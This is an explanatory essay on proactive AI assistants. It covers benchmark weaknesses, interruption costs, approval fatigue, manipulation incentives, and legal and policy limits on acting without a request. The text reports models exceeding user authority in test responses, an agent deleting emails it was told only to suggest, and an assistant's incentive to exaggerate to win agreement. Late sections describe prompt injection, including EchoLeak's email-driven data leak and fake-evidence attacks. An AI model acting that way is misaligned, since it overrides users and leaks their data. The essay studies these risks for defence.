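No test in the table gives extra weight to harmful false alarms. HALO-Arena comes closest, since people reject interventions that are premature or excessive. But a needless reminder and a wrong message to a client each count as one rejection, even though the message could do far more damage.

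Using a language model as the judge is cheap but can distort the results. GPT-5.4 wrote the scoring criteria for ProactBench and judged the replies, and the closely related GPT-5.5 scored highest at the end of tasks. On a subset of conversations, Harfi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with judges from other companies. GPT-5.5 still scored highest, but its lead fell from 25.5 points to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and to 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

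Model judges can also overlook things that people care about. In Proactivity-Gym, they rated users' likely trust in Claude Opus 5 at about 4.25 out of 5, even though it went as far as the user wanted only about half the time. Oh and colleagues then showed 30 people week-long logs in which the agent's work was always correct. Participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about approval, and rose by only 1.27 when it started respecting them again.

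The same participants cared a lot about timing. They accepted correct help in only 27% of their answers when it competed with the user's current work, but accepted help that the agent prepared overnight in 98%, even though it needed correcting in the morning. A test that scores only correctness would rank the correct help higher, even though participants accepted it far less often. But they were reading about someone else's week, and might be less patient if their own work needed correcting.

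Lu and colleagues' judge learned to copy people's verdicts, but Pei and colleagues had less success with Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it on 7,600 of their human judgments, and on 400 other responses its verdict matched the human one 56% of the time. People accepted 55% of all responses in the study, so a judge that approved everything would probably have done about as well. A larger model might do better, but for now this kind of judgment seems to need people.

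### From test scores to real use

An assistant that scores well in a test can still give users a poor experience, because people need help much less often in daily life than in tests. The cautious assistant from earlier caught 60% of needs and stepped in at 20% of the moments when the consultant needed nothing. She needed help at half the checks in the test, but in daily life she might need it at only one in 50.

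In 1,000 checks, there are then 20 real needs, and the assistant catches 12 of them. It also interrupts her at 196 of the 980 checks when she needs no help. Its precision falls from 75% to 6% and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.11, although its behaviour has not changed. At OpenClaw's default of 48 checks a day, it would interrupt her needlessly about nine times a day. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it would have to cut its false alarms from 20% of the checks when she needs no help to about 1.2%.

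HALO-Arena's scores have the same limit. Every scenario contains a need, and Pei and colleagues say their mix of cases doesn't estimate how often needs or mistakes occur in everyday life. Each judgment is also independent of earlier ones, so the scores don't account for a user's irritation at repeated interruptions.

Each score also applies only to a particular combination of model and program. Changing the program alone raised Claude Opus 5's score for handling competing tasks by 21 points. HALO-Arena includes recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but neither it nor Proactivity-Gym tested GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with. Neither benchmark tested Dots, Claude Duet or Muse as complete products, with the approval steps and separate checks that could stop some mistakes before they reach anyone.

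The results are more useful for showing what an agent cannot yet do. If a model overlooks a clear need when all the evidence is available, or ignores a restriction it has just read, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a real mailbox, which is larger and messier.

### Is a hidden need just the author's guess?

In nearly all these tests, the test writer had to make up the user's need because the user never stated it. A high score may therefore show only that the model guesses what the test writer would guess. This is a particular worry when the test writer is also a language model.

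This objection applies most to PROBE, because GPT-4.1 generated its cases and each has exactly one correct action. If a colleague hasn't sent a document, the answer key may count reminding him as correct and telling his manager as wrong. Someone who knows that he ignores reminders might tell the manager instead. Simulated users don't solve the problem, because their preferences are whatever the author wrote into their descriptions.

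People who didn't write a test can check its author's guess about what users need. Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro their criteria for a good reply at the end of a task and had people compare the results with its ordinary replies. Leaving out ties, people preferred the replies written to the criteria in 80% of 144 comparisons. So other people also thought most of the needs the researchers had planted were worth addressing. However, the user in these cases was going to get a reply anyway, so the study doesn't show that people would welcome the same advice as an interruption.

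HALO-Arena's judges see the evidence and what the agent did, then decide whether the help was acceptable. They don't require a single right answer, so an agent can succeed with an action that the scenario's author never thought of.

But people often disagree about such cases. Before the test began, two reviewers checked each HALO-Arena scenario for problems with its evidence, timing and possible help. For 165 of the 400 scenarios, one reviewer approved and the other didn't. The researchers revised 111 scenarios because of the reviews. During the test, only one person judged each response, so the results don't show how often a second judge would have agreed. The judges also had broadly similar backgrounds.

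The reply therefore works for needs that are clear to anyone who reads the evidence. If the consultant's booking overlaps with her call, a model that misses the overlap has failed, no matter who wrote the test case. The reply works less well when the right answer depends on her private reasons. A stranger may think she obviously wants to move the call, when she actually plans to take it from the departure lounge because her flight is always late. Only she can judge that case, so studies of people using assistants in their own work are also needed.

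## Do proactive assistants save their users' attention?

Proactive assistants can save attention, but mostly when they make suggestions infrequently and at natural breaks in the user's work. In studies, programmers took about half as long to make sense of an unrequested suggestion as of an answer they had asked for. But suggestions also broke their concentration, and programmers disliked an assistant that made too many, even though it helped them get more done.

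These results are relevant to an older argument about whether people will have time to keep choosing what AI systems work on.

### Drexler's services and the attention objection

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI services could together become as capable as a single system that pursues its own goals in the world, which is how writers have often imagined advanced AI. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, for a purpose that people set. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could cover every kind of task without any one system needing broad goals.

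Drexler expects people to keep making the big decisions. Missile guidance and financial trading may happen too fast for people to decide, but strategic choices leave time to compare options. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest it and let a person choose.

The objection is that choosing takes attention, which people have little of. Bayesian Investor (2022), a blog post that mostly agrees with Drexler, illustrates this with an imaginary pizza company. The owner can control a few hundred employees by telling his cooks to follow his recipe exactly, but by then this "takes most of my attention". With thousands, he has to give them broader goals, such as balancing taste against health, and let them work out the details. To build a business empire, he stops managing and invests in many companies, rewarding them for profit without looking closely at how they earn it.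 Each broader goal saves him attention. The post concludes that people will be tempted to do the same with AI because supervising it takes attention.

In *AI that acts before you ask is the next leap in intelligence*, Nirghin and Nirghin argue that attention runs short even before users begin supervising an AI system. Users first have to notice a problem, remember that AI could help, and describe what they want. The essay calls this limit "human cognitive bandwidth" and presents proactive AI as the way past it.

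A proactive assistant looks like a compromise. It finds work by itself, so the user doesn't have to set every task, but it is supposed to serve her ends rather than its own. Drexler's account allows for this, since he lists "inferred preferences" alongside requests and feedback as guides to what a new service is for.

An assistant that proposes tasks for the user to approve saves attention only if judging its proposals takes less attention than coming up with the tasks. Wespiser (2026) points out that every prompt, answer and correction already takes attention, and argues that an agent that needs supervision at every step isn't automation.

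Drexler's partial answer is for agents to share what they learn. Supervising an agent might be intolerable if it needed human advice whenever it met a common situation for the first time, but if thousands of agents shared their lessons, each user would have to give very little advice. This should work for knowledge that many users need, such as how an airline handles booking changes. It works less well for personal preferences, because the assistant can't learn from other users whether the consultant would rather move this client's call or her flight.

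### Experiments with students

Programming is a convenient test of the compromise because an assistant has access to most of the relevant work and researchers can measure the results. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python code for 40 minutes. Each student spent half the time with an ordinary chatbot and half with one of three proactive assistants, all running on GPT-4o.

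The basic proactive assistant read the student's code and offered up to three suggestions at a time, each summarised in one sentence that the student could expand. It made no suggestions while the student was typing and usually waited at least 20 seconds between offers. A second version could also preview how a suggestion would change the code. A third, more persistent version waited only five seconds and offered up to five suggestions.

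| Version | Increase in test cases passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With previews | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

All three versions improved on the chatbot, but students often found the persistent version distracting or annoying. They expanded more suggestions per task with it than with the basic version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 compared with 3.1). These differences were not statistically significant, though they are what one would expect if students kept looking at suggestions they had no use for.

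The experiment probably overstates the value of initiative, because only the proactive assistants could see the student's code. One student called the chatbot "pretty useless" because it had no information about what the student was trying to do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from access to the code, which a chatbot could be given without making it proactive.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students each use three versions of a coding assistant with the same model and instructions. The first only answered requests. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third also did this, but it showed a cursor where it was working and attached its conversations to the relevant lines of code. Students had up to 30 minutes for each task.

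| Measure | Answers only | Proactive | Proactive, with a visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| How disruptive students found it, from 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The students interpreted the proactive assistants' messages much faster than those from the assistant that only answered, but they didn't finish their tasks significantly sooner. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average. The students also spent about the same time writing each message to either kind of assistant.

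The number of messages may help explain why. The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times over 36 tasks, or about once every minute and a half. Reading two messages at 19 seconds each takes longer than reading one at 34.5. The students engaged with 53% of the interventions and ignored or missed 35%. The other 12% were disruptive, meaning the students stopped to look, found nothing useful, and dismissed or undid what the assistant had done.

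### Developers in their own work

Students on a set task may put up with more interruptions than people with deadlines. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues therefore followed 15 professional developers through five days of normal work. The assistant, ProAIDE, suggested code improvements inside Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, which employed two of the researchers.

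ProAIDE could offer help after a developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction, rejected one of the AI's edits, or saved a finished piece of work to the project's history (a commit). It stepped in 229 times, about three times per developer per day.

The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that followed a commit, but dismissed 62% of those that followed a rejected edit. In an earlier round of interviews, one developer said they write code first and improve it later, so a review should wait until the code feels ready. The developers took 45.4 seconds to interpret well-timed proactive suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for responses they had requested. Selection could explain part of this difference, if the developers dismissed confusing suggestions without reading them closely.

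Pu and colleagues also found that timing mattered. The students in their study engaged with about two-thirds of the messages that arrived just after they ran their program, when they had new output to deal with and often wanted help. Debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions but only four disruptions, while 18 disruptions happened when students were writing planned code.

The assistant was less successful at guessing what a student was thinking. It treated a long pause as a sign that the student had attention to spare, but students said they were often working through a hard problem. It treated comments in the code as requests for help, though some students wrote them as notes to themselves. When a student finished a block of code, it tended to acknowledge this and ask whether she needed anything else. Students ignored about half of these messages.

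All three studies involve programmers, who have unusually clear breaks in their work. Running a program or making a commit leaves a record that an assistant can detect. The consultant may finish thinking about a client's problem without touching her computer, so her assistant would have more trouble finding a good moment.

### When does a proposal pay for itself?

Let *s* be the seconds that an accepted proposal saves, *r* the seconds it takes to read any proposal, *f* the seconds of lost focus, and *a* the share of proposals the user accepts. Each proposal then saves *a* × *s* seconds on average and costs *r* + *f*, so the assistant saves time when:

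*a* > (*r* + *f*) / *s*

The earlier rule for acting also applies when gains and losses are measured in seconds. If an accepted proposal saves 300 seconds and each proposal takes 20 seconds to read, the user needs to accept 20 / 300, or about 7%, of proposals to break even. If each proposal also loses her another 100 seconds of focus, she needs to accept 120 / 300, or 40%.

The sum should include lost focus because reading time is only part of an interruption. Pu and colleagues cite research on software developers that divides an interruption into stopping work, dealing with whatever interrupted it, and resuming it. Resuming work takes developers significant time and makes errors and frustration more likely. The 100 seconds is only an illustration, since the real figure depends on the person and the task.

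| When the user sees the proposal | Reading | Lost focus | Acceptance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a natural break | 20 seconds | None | 7% |
| With nine others, in one interruption | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 10% |
| Alone, during focused work | 20 seconds | 100 seconds | 40% |
| Alone, during focused work, if it takes as long to read as ProAIDE's | 45 seconds | 100 seconds | 48% |

The same ten proposals can therefore waste time if they arrive one by one and save time if they arrive together. Urgent warnings can't wait, but people seem to prefer that other proposals do. Oh and colleagues asked 30 participants to imagine help that needed only ten minutes of review and didn't conflict with a deadline or tie up anything they were using, and 64% still preferred the assistant to do the work overnight.

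The measured engagement rates of 52% and 53% may overstate acceptance, because people can engage with a suggestion without using it. Pu and colleagues, for example, counted a reply to the assistant as engagement. If people used only half of the suggestions they engaged with, acceptance would be about 26%, which would be more than enough for suggestions that arrive at a break but too low for those that interrupt focused work. Developers dismissed 62% of the offers ProAIDE made after a rejected edit, so they accepted at most 38%, which is below the 48% in the last row.

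In daily life, acceptance could be far lower. In the earlier example, the cautious assistant sent the consultant 208 messages, and only 12 met a real need. If she accepts those 12 and each saves her five minutes, she saves an hour. Reading all 208 takes her 69 minutes, so she loses time even if no message breaks her concentration. If each message also disrupts her focus for another 100 seconds, she loses almost seven hours in total to save one.

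The 300 seconds may also be too generous. Suppose a suggestion only saves the developer from asking a question. On Kuo and colleagues' figures, she would take 101.4 seconds to interpret the answer to her question, but takes 45.4 to interpret the suggestion. Reading 100 suggestions would therefore take her 4,540 seconds, about as long as interpreting the answers to 45 questions. The suggestions reduce her reading time only if more than about 45% of them replace a question she would otherwise have asked. On the figures from Pu and colleagues' study, this break-even point is about 54%. Both percentages would be lower if they counted the time she saves by not writing the question.

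The sum also leaves out benefits other than saved time. If the consultant had overlooked Thursday's clash, a warning would add to her work, because she would have to write to the client. It would still be valuable, because missing the call could damage her business. One such warning might make up for many useless messages.

### From setting goals to reviewing proposals

With a proactive assistant, the user spends less effort deciding what to ask for and more effort judging the assistant's proposals. Most current products make this judgment a formal step by requiring the user's approval for emails and purchases.

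Half of the 18 students in Pu and colleagues' study came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they watched and reviewed. One described "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". Some welcomed the change because it let them focus on the overall design. Others worried that they no longer understood their own code well enough to maintain it. Four said they still felt in control, and one of them liked being asked before the assistant did anything.

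In discussing AI research, Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved. They can participate in the work, which may slow it down. They can also guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it so that they can step in if something goes wrong. An approval step is a form of participation because the assistant cannot continue until the user answers. If the consultant instead gives standing permission to reschedule internal meetings and reviews a list of changes on Fridays, she is guiding and monitoring. This takes less of her attention, but she finds out about mistakes after they have happened. Drexler notes that systems with direct effects on the world raise concerns that basic research does not.

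Nirghin and Nirghin reject requiring the user's approval for every consequential action, because proactive AI is supposed to work while its user focuses on something else. They would give it authority over certain areas, require it to ask in defined circumstances, and keep thorough logs. This would reduce interruptions, but the user would still have to choose the areas and read the logs.

#### Do people read what they approve?

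People who receive many approval requests may start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. A high approval rate doesn't show whether this is happening, because it could come from an excellent assistant or an inattentive user. If 95 of an assistant's 100 proposals are right, a user who reads them all carefully approves 95, while a user who reads none approves all 100.

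Chen and colleagues recorded 75 cases in which a student explicitly accepted or rejected a suggestion, and 69 (92%) were acceptances. This rate is weak evidence about approval fatigue. Pressing "accept" only added the suggestion to the chat, where the student could ask about it, and students more often expanded, copied or previewed suggestions without pressing either button.

A tutorial had warned the students that the suggested code might be wrong and that they should check it carefully. When they explained why they disliked some suggestions, they complained that they were irrelevant but never mentioned mistakes. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the tasks were limited in scope. The students may also not have noticed the mistakes.

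A better test would be to insert a few clearly wrong proposals and count how many the user approves. If she approves nine out of ten, the approval step provides very little protection.

Even without such a test, we have good reason to expect approval fatigue, because users catch fewer mistakes by checking as the assistant improves. If a proposal takes 20 seconds to read and one in 20 is wrong, a careful user spends 400 seconds on average for each mistake she catches. If one in 100 is wrong, she spends 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour. This may be worthwhile for messages to clients, but hardly for reminders she can delete. If the assistant asks for approval of both in the same way, she learns to treat them alike.

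Bayesian Investor sees a precedent in chess, where a person and a program made a strong team for about a decade, until human errors made the person mostly a liability. The post suggests that people who check individual AI decisions will also make enough mistakes to create pressure to remove those people from the process. The comparison is imperfect because chess has a fixed objective that a program can learn. The consultant is the authority on what she wants, so even her unreliable checks can give the assistant information it lacks.

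An assistant's mistakes can also make people check too much. When an assistant in Oh and colleagues' logs overstepped and then went back to respecting the user's wishes, participants' average trust ended at 3.43 out of 5, down from 4.43 at the start, even though they rated its last action 4.71 for appropriateness. A user whose trust has dropped might keep reading every proposal closely long after the assistant has stopped overstepping, so one unapproved calendar entry could take far more of her attention than the approval request would have.

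### Do suggestions change what people want?

So far, the consultant's aims have been fixed and the assistant has only helped her achieve them. A warning about Thursday's clash helps her keep both her client and her flight, which she already wanted to do. But if the assistant suggests every week that she take on another client, she might come to want a bigger business than she had planned. The services picture depends on people setting their own aims, so it would matter if the assistant's suggestions were gradually setting them instead.

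In the programming studies, the assistants' suggestions mostly served aims that users already had. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 33% of students working on one type of task wrote their own tests with a proactive assistant, compared with 13% with the chatbot. The instructions had told them to write tests, so the assistant changed their behaviour by helping them do what they were already supposed to do. Some students also said it suggested improvements they would never have thought to request.

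The students did not always adopt the assistant's priorities. Five of the six suggestions they explicitly rejected were about making code more efficient or better organised. Chen and colleagues think this could be because the study emphasised correct code, so the students had little reason to improve it in other ways.

There is more evidence that assistants change how people see their own role. One student in Pu and colleagues' study said they had wanted to solve the problem at first, but ended up looking for the keywords that would make the assistant solve it. Over months, such a change in aim could affect which skills a person wants to keep.

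These experiments cannot show whether suggestions change people's longer-term aims, because the researchers set the tasks and the sessions were short. A suitable study would ask people about their plans, randomly give some of them a proactive assistant for several months, and ask again some time after it was switched off. A change would not always be bad. Someone who learns from an assistant that she can afford to work four days a week may decide she wants to, and be glad it told her.

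Drexler distinguishes help from manipulation by what a designer optimises an adviser to do. Suppose the consultant's assistant can either describe the clash accurately or exaggerate the danger of losing the client. There is a 50% chance that she will agree to move the call if the message is accurate, and a 90% chance if it is exaggerated. Moving the call is worth 10 to her in either case. If the designer scores the assistant on the results it brings about, the accurate message scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and the exaggerated one scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the assistant has an incentive to exaggerate.

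Drexler's solution scores advice by how good the result would be *if* the user accepted it. Both messages then score 10, so exaggeration gains nothing. This removes a reason to manipulate the user without requiring anyone to define manipulation.

The method is harder to apply to proactive assistants than to advisers that wait for questions. It can rank options for Thursday, but a proactive assistant also has to choose which parts of the consultant's life to bring up. If it sends her ten good suggestions about work and none about her family, each may score well even though together they pull her attention towards work. The method also conflicts with the common practice of learning from which suggestions people accept, because that practice rewards an assistant for wording that gets people to accept.

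Competition could weaken the method too. Drexler warns that if developers compete for demand, the most popular advice may be appealing rather than useful, and that some services will harm people who welcome them. AI companies try to increase their monthly users and the length of each session, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, so they have a reason to contact users in ways that bring them back. An assistant that saved the consultant as much attention as possible would often have nothing to tell her, and she would spend less time using it.

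## When does an inferred need give permission to act?

An inferred need only justifies looking into a problem, preparing a solution and telling the user about it. Permission to write to other people, spend money or do anything else that is hard to undo has to come from something the user has expressed, even if the assistant is sure the user would approve and asking would take up their attention. The law lets people act for someone who hasn't asked them to, but expects them to consult that person first if waiting would do no harm.

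### Evidence and authority

Suppose the consultant's assistant is 99% sure that Thursday's call has to move, because the ticket is in her name and she has told a friend by email that she will be on board. This strong evidence of a problem doesn't settle whether the assistant may write to the client. The consultant may prefer to phone, have a colleague take the call, or keep her travel plans to herself.

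Pei and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a calendar entry for a trip. An agent that sees the entry may check a database for supplies and a file for permission to buy them. Its findings can justify a reminder without permitting a purchase. In their test, models went beyond what the evidence or the user's authority supported in 18.6% of responses about social and cultural life and 11.9% of those about health. The models also carried out actions about four times as often in the social cases, which gave them more chances to overstep.

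Asking the consultant is still useful even if the assistant also estimates a 99% chance that she would approve of the message, because both estimates come from the same user model. If the assistant has mistaken a colleague's booking for hers, it will be wrong about both the clash and her approval. Permission that she has expressed herself doesn't depend on the assistant's guesses, so requiring it can stop an action based on a wrong guess.

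If the assistant's confidence counted as permission, strangers could also make it act by faking evidence of a need. Anyone who knows the consultant's address, for example, can send her something that looks like a booking.

Small error rates matter more for software than for one human secretary. A secretary who sends ten unrequested messages a week, 99% of them welcome, sends an unwelcome one about every ten weeks. An AI assistant that does the same for a million users sends 100,000 unwelcome messages a week.

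Good human assistants act on what they think their employers want, and an employer who had to approve everything would soon replace them. But a secretary who moves a call usually has more to go on than a guess. Managing the calendar is part of her job, and she has moved calls before without complaint, whereas on her first day she would probably have asked.

### Request, standing permission and presumed consent

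Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, treats the secretary's position similarly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes that the principal, the person she acts for, wants her to act. Her belief must rest on what the principal has expressed to her through words or conduct.

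Authority also covers the steps needed to carry out an instruction. "Make sure I can catch Thursday's flight" arguably allows the assistant to move the consultant's call, but "Tell me about any clashes" does not. Her email to a friend is good evidence that she will fly, but it isn't evidence of what she permits the assistant to do.

| Source of authority | What the user has expressed | What it allows in the flight example | How it can go wrong |
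|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Ask the client for Friday at 10:00" | Sending that message | The assistant misreads the request or adds to it |
| Standing permission | "You may move calls that clash with my flights" | Sending such a message without asking again | The permission is vague, out of date or broader than she realised |
| Presumed consent | Nothing about this action | At most a brief warning to the client, if nobody can reach her and the call is about to start | The assistant guesses wrongly what she would have said |

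Linking a mailbox probably expresses permission only to read it, but the link may also let the assistant send mail. Max-EuP's *Authority of Agents* explains that European private law separates an agent's external relationship, with third parties, from its internal one, with the principal. The client sees only the external relationship. If the assistant writes from the consultant's address and offers a free hour of work to make up for moving the call, the client may be entitled to rely on the offer even though the consultant never permitted it. The consultant might then have a claim against the assistant's maker, but the client would still expect the free hour.

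### Help that nobody requested

Civil-law countries have rules for people who look after someone else's affairs without being asked, such as a neighbour who has a burst pipe repaired while the owner is abroad. In Germany these are sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*. They differ from the rules on a mandate, in which one person entrusts a task to another who agrees to do it without payment, according to the German Civil Code's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*. Someone who intervenes without a mandate or any other entitlement has three main duties:

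1. She must act as the other person's interests require, in view of that person's real or presumed will.
2. She must tell the other person as soon as feasible.
3. She must wait for the other person's decision, unless waiting would be dangerous.

If the help matches the other person's interests and wishes, the helper can claim her expenses. If it goes against those wishes and she should have realised this, she is liable for the resulting damage even if she was otherwise careful. A helper who tries to avert a danger is liable only for intent or gross negligence.

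Suppose the assistant finds the clash on Monday, while the consultant is at her desk. Moving the call probably serves her interests. But the assistant can tell her at once, and waiting until the evening for her answer will do no harm, so it has to wait. The duty to wait depends on the danger of delay, so it applies whether the assistant is 64% or 99% confident.

Now suppose the assistant doesn't notice the clash until 2:50 on Thursday, when the consultant is in the air with her phone off and the client will join the call in ten minutes. Nobody can ask the consultant what she wants, so her presumed will becomes relevant. Telling the client that she may be unable to join would spare the client a wait, reveal little, and let the consultant choose the new time. Proposing a meeting on Friday would go further than the urgency requires. Even the shorter message is debatable, since a missed business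 call may not count as a danger.

If she had told the assistant never to write to her clients, her real will would determine whether it could. The German Civil Code disregards a person's contrary will only when a duty in the public interest or a legal duty to support someone would otherwise not be met in time.

The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (2009), a model code by European legal scholars, has similar rules in Book V, on "benevolent intervention". The intervener must act mainly to benefit the other person and have a reasonable ground for acting. An intervener who had a reasonable opportunity to find out what the other person wanted, but did not do so, has no such ground. An assistant can message its user at almost any time, so this condition would rule out most unrequested action on the user's behalf.

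#### When the intervener is software

All these rules assume that the intervener is a person. A program cannot owe a duty or pay damages, so a court would first have to decide who legally sent the message. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the consultant herself wrote to her client, so nobody else has intervened in her affairs.

A court could instead treat the company that runs the assistant as the intervener. But the German rules apply only to someone who acts without an instruction or other entitlement, and the company's contract with her may give it one. If the terms of service allow the assistant to "help manage your schedule", the company could argue that this entitled it to move the call. She could reply that the phrase is too vague to entitle it to do much.

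The company's motives could matter too. If the company earned a commission on the later flight its assistant booked for her, it would be harder to argue that the company acted mainly for her benefit.

The German Civil Code also limits the liability of interveners who lack the legal capacity to make contracts, such as children. This limit is a poor model for software, even though software also lacks that capacity. It protects vulnerable people, but applied to software it would protect a company at its customer's expense.

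Presumed consent could also become routine for an assistant. A neighbour may deal with one burst pipe in a lifetime, but an assistant that checks for problems every half hour could find an urgent reason to presume consent several times a week. The consultant can avoid this by giving the assistant standing permission to act in certain emergencies, within limits she chooses. She might write, "If you can't reach me and a call starts within 15 minutes, tell the client I may be delayed, and nothing else."

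### How OpenAI and Anthropic write down the limit

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that the assistant and the user both understand. The scope covers which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The assistant may not go beyond the scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, but it can ask for a wider one.

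This rule is stricter than German law, under which a human helper might lawfully warn the client at 2:50 on Thursday. An assistant could do so only if its scope covered such a message. In an OpenAI example similar to the flight case, a user is having trouble with a peer. The assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own.

Products that start work on their own can still comply, because a product's design may establish the scope. A user who turns on background research for her dot has agreed to it. But the scope has to be clear to both sides, and it probably isn't if she accepted a default setting without reading what it did.

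The 2025 edition also proposes that the assistant record the scope in a semi-structured form, with fields for permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and constraints on each tool. None of these fields covers whose idea the work was, so the record would not settle whether permission for routine scheduling messages extends to messages that were the assistant's own idea. The consultant could specify this in a further free-text field, but only if she anticipated the question.

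Every scope must also have a deadline, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. This suits a single task such as booking a trip. With an assistant that runs for years, the consultant would have to renew her permissions now and then. This would be a small nuisance, but she would notice any that no longer fit her clients or her job.

#### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI replaced that edition several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may rely on her earlier remark that she values predictable hours, if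 it shows that assumption and lets her correct it.

Understanding a user better does not widen the scope of what a model may do. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, models still may not exceed their limits, even for the user's own good. Standing permission also has limits. A model with permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 must still stop if the supplier's bank details change. Criminals often commit invoice fraud by swapping in a new account number, and a user who approved routine payments has not approved payments to a new account.

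The new edition also addresses predicted consent. A model may help a user reflect before she sends an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made", according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby, and the model has access to an old order confirmation in which she told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy to the new order. It would be wrong to ignore the allergy, but also wrong to tell the new restaurant without asking, because even a need this strong doesn't give the model authority to disclose her health information. As thezvi points out, the example is odd because pad thai normally contains peanuts. It is also an easy case, since the user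 is there to answer. If she weren't, the model could hold the order.

The new edition also lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should limit its side effects, which used to be a fixed rule. This may change little, since users could already decide which side effects to accept as part of the scope. But it does make their understanding of what they are accepting matter more.

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants, and the company says current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

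#### Anthropic's framework

The five principles of Anthropic's August 2025 framework for trustworthy agents are human control, alignment with human values, secure interactions, transparency and privacy. In Anthropic's products, users exercise control mostly by setting each kind of action to always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked. The consultant could let Claude read her calendar at any time but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

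This separates reading from acting, as the flight example requires. But like OpenAI's record, it sorts actions by type, not by whether the user or the assistant thought of them. Another feature, Plan Mode in Anthropic's coding tool, has Claude show its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. That works well when the user has set the task, because she can compare the plan with her request. If she didn't request the work, she would first have to decide whether it is worth doing.

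Anthropic also creates ambiguous situations in training and rewards Claude for pausing instead of assuming. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This suggests that Claude adjusts to difficulty, but how often it asks during a task doesn't show whether it should have started the task.

### What can go wrong when nobody asked

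A user who has just made a request is usually waiting for the result and may notice a mistake, but nobody is waiting for unrequested work. If an assistant that runs every half hour misfiles a client's contract at one in the morning, it will have had twelve more chances to build on the mistake by the time the consultant wakes at seven. OpenAI's 2025 edition therefore tells models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, back up data before irreversible ones, and record how to undo what they did. In one example, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead.

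These precautions fail if the agent loses track of its instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that she had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway. She believed that the program had dropped her instruction when it condensed a long history to save space. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. If this had happened overnight, she would not have found out until morning. The agent was not acting purely on its own initiative, since she had asked for help with her inbox, but she had forbidden the deletions.

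#### Messages from strangers

An assistant with standing access to a mailbox reads whatever arrives, including messages from people who want to misuse it. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that an agent will follow them. An attacker may need only the user's email address to reach such an assistant, whereas a chatbot user chooses what to paste into the conversation.

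In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email from an outsider could make Copilot leak information from the recipient's files, even if the recipient never opened a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. The attack depended on the user asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but an assistant that searches the mailbox on a timer could retrieve it without being asked anything.

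OpenAI's 2025 edition gives no authority to instructions in web pages, quoted text or the output of tools unless the user or someone higher in the chain of command has delegated it. By default, then, the assistant may use the information in an email but not follow its instructions. This is the right rule, but it does not deal with false evidence. Suppose someone sends the consultant a fake notice that her flight now leaves at 2:30. The notice contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them would not catch it. The assistant may still infer that the flight clashes with her call, and it would move the call if it were allowed to act on that inference alone.

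Read-only access reduces the damage but doesn't rule it out. The 2025 edition counts even a web page request as a side effect if it contains sensitive information, because whoever runs the page can record it. An assistant that looks up a client's name and details of her case has disclosed them without sending a message. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise injections, monitors for attacks and pays outside experts to test its defences, but says that these measures combined don't guarantee protection.

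#### Other people and sensitive inferences

A mailbox contains a lot of information about people who never agreed to let an assistant read it. Clubic describes one of OpenAI's new examples, in which a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. When the model writes a birthday invitation, it should choose an activity that suits him, such as mini-golf, without mentioning why. In another example, the user is pregnant and asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model may mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy.

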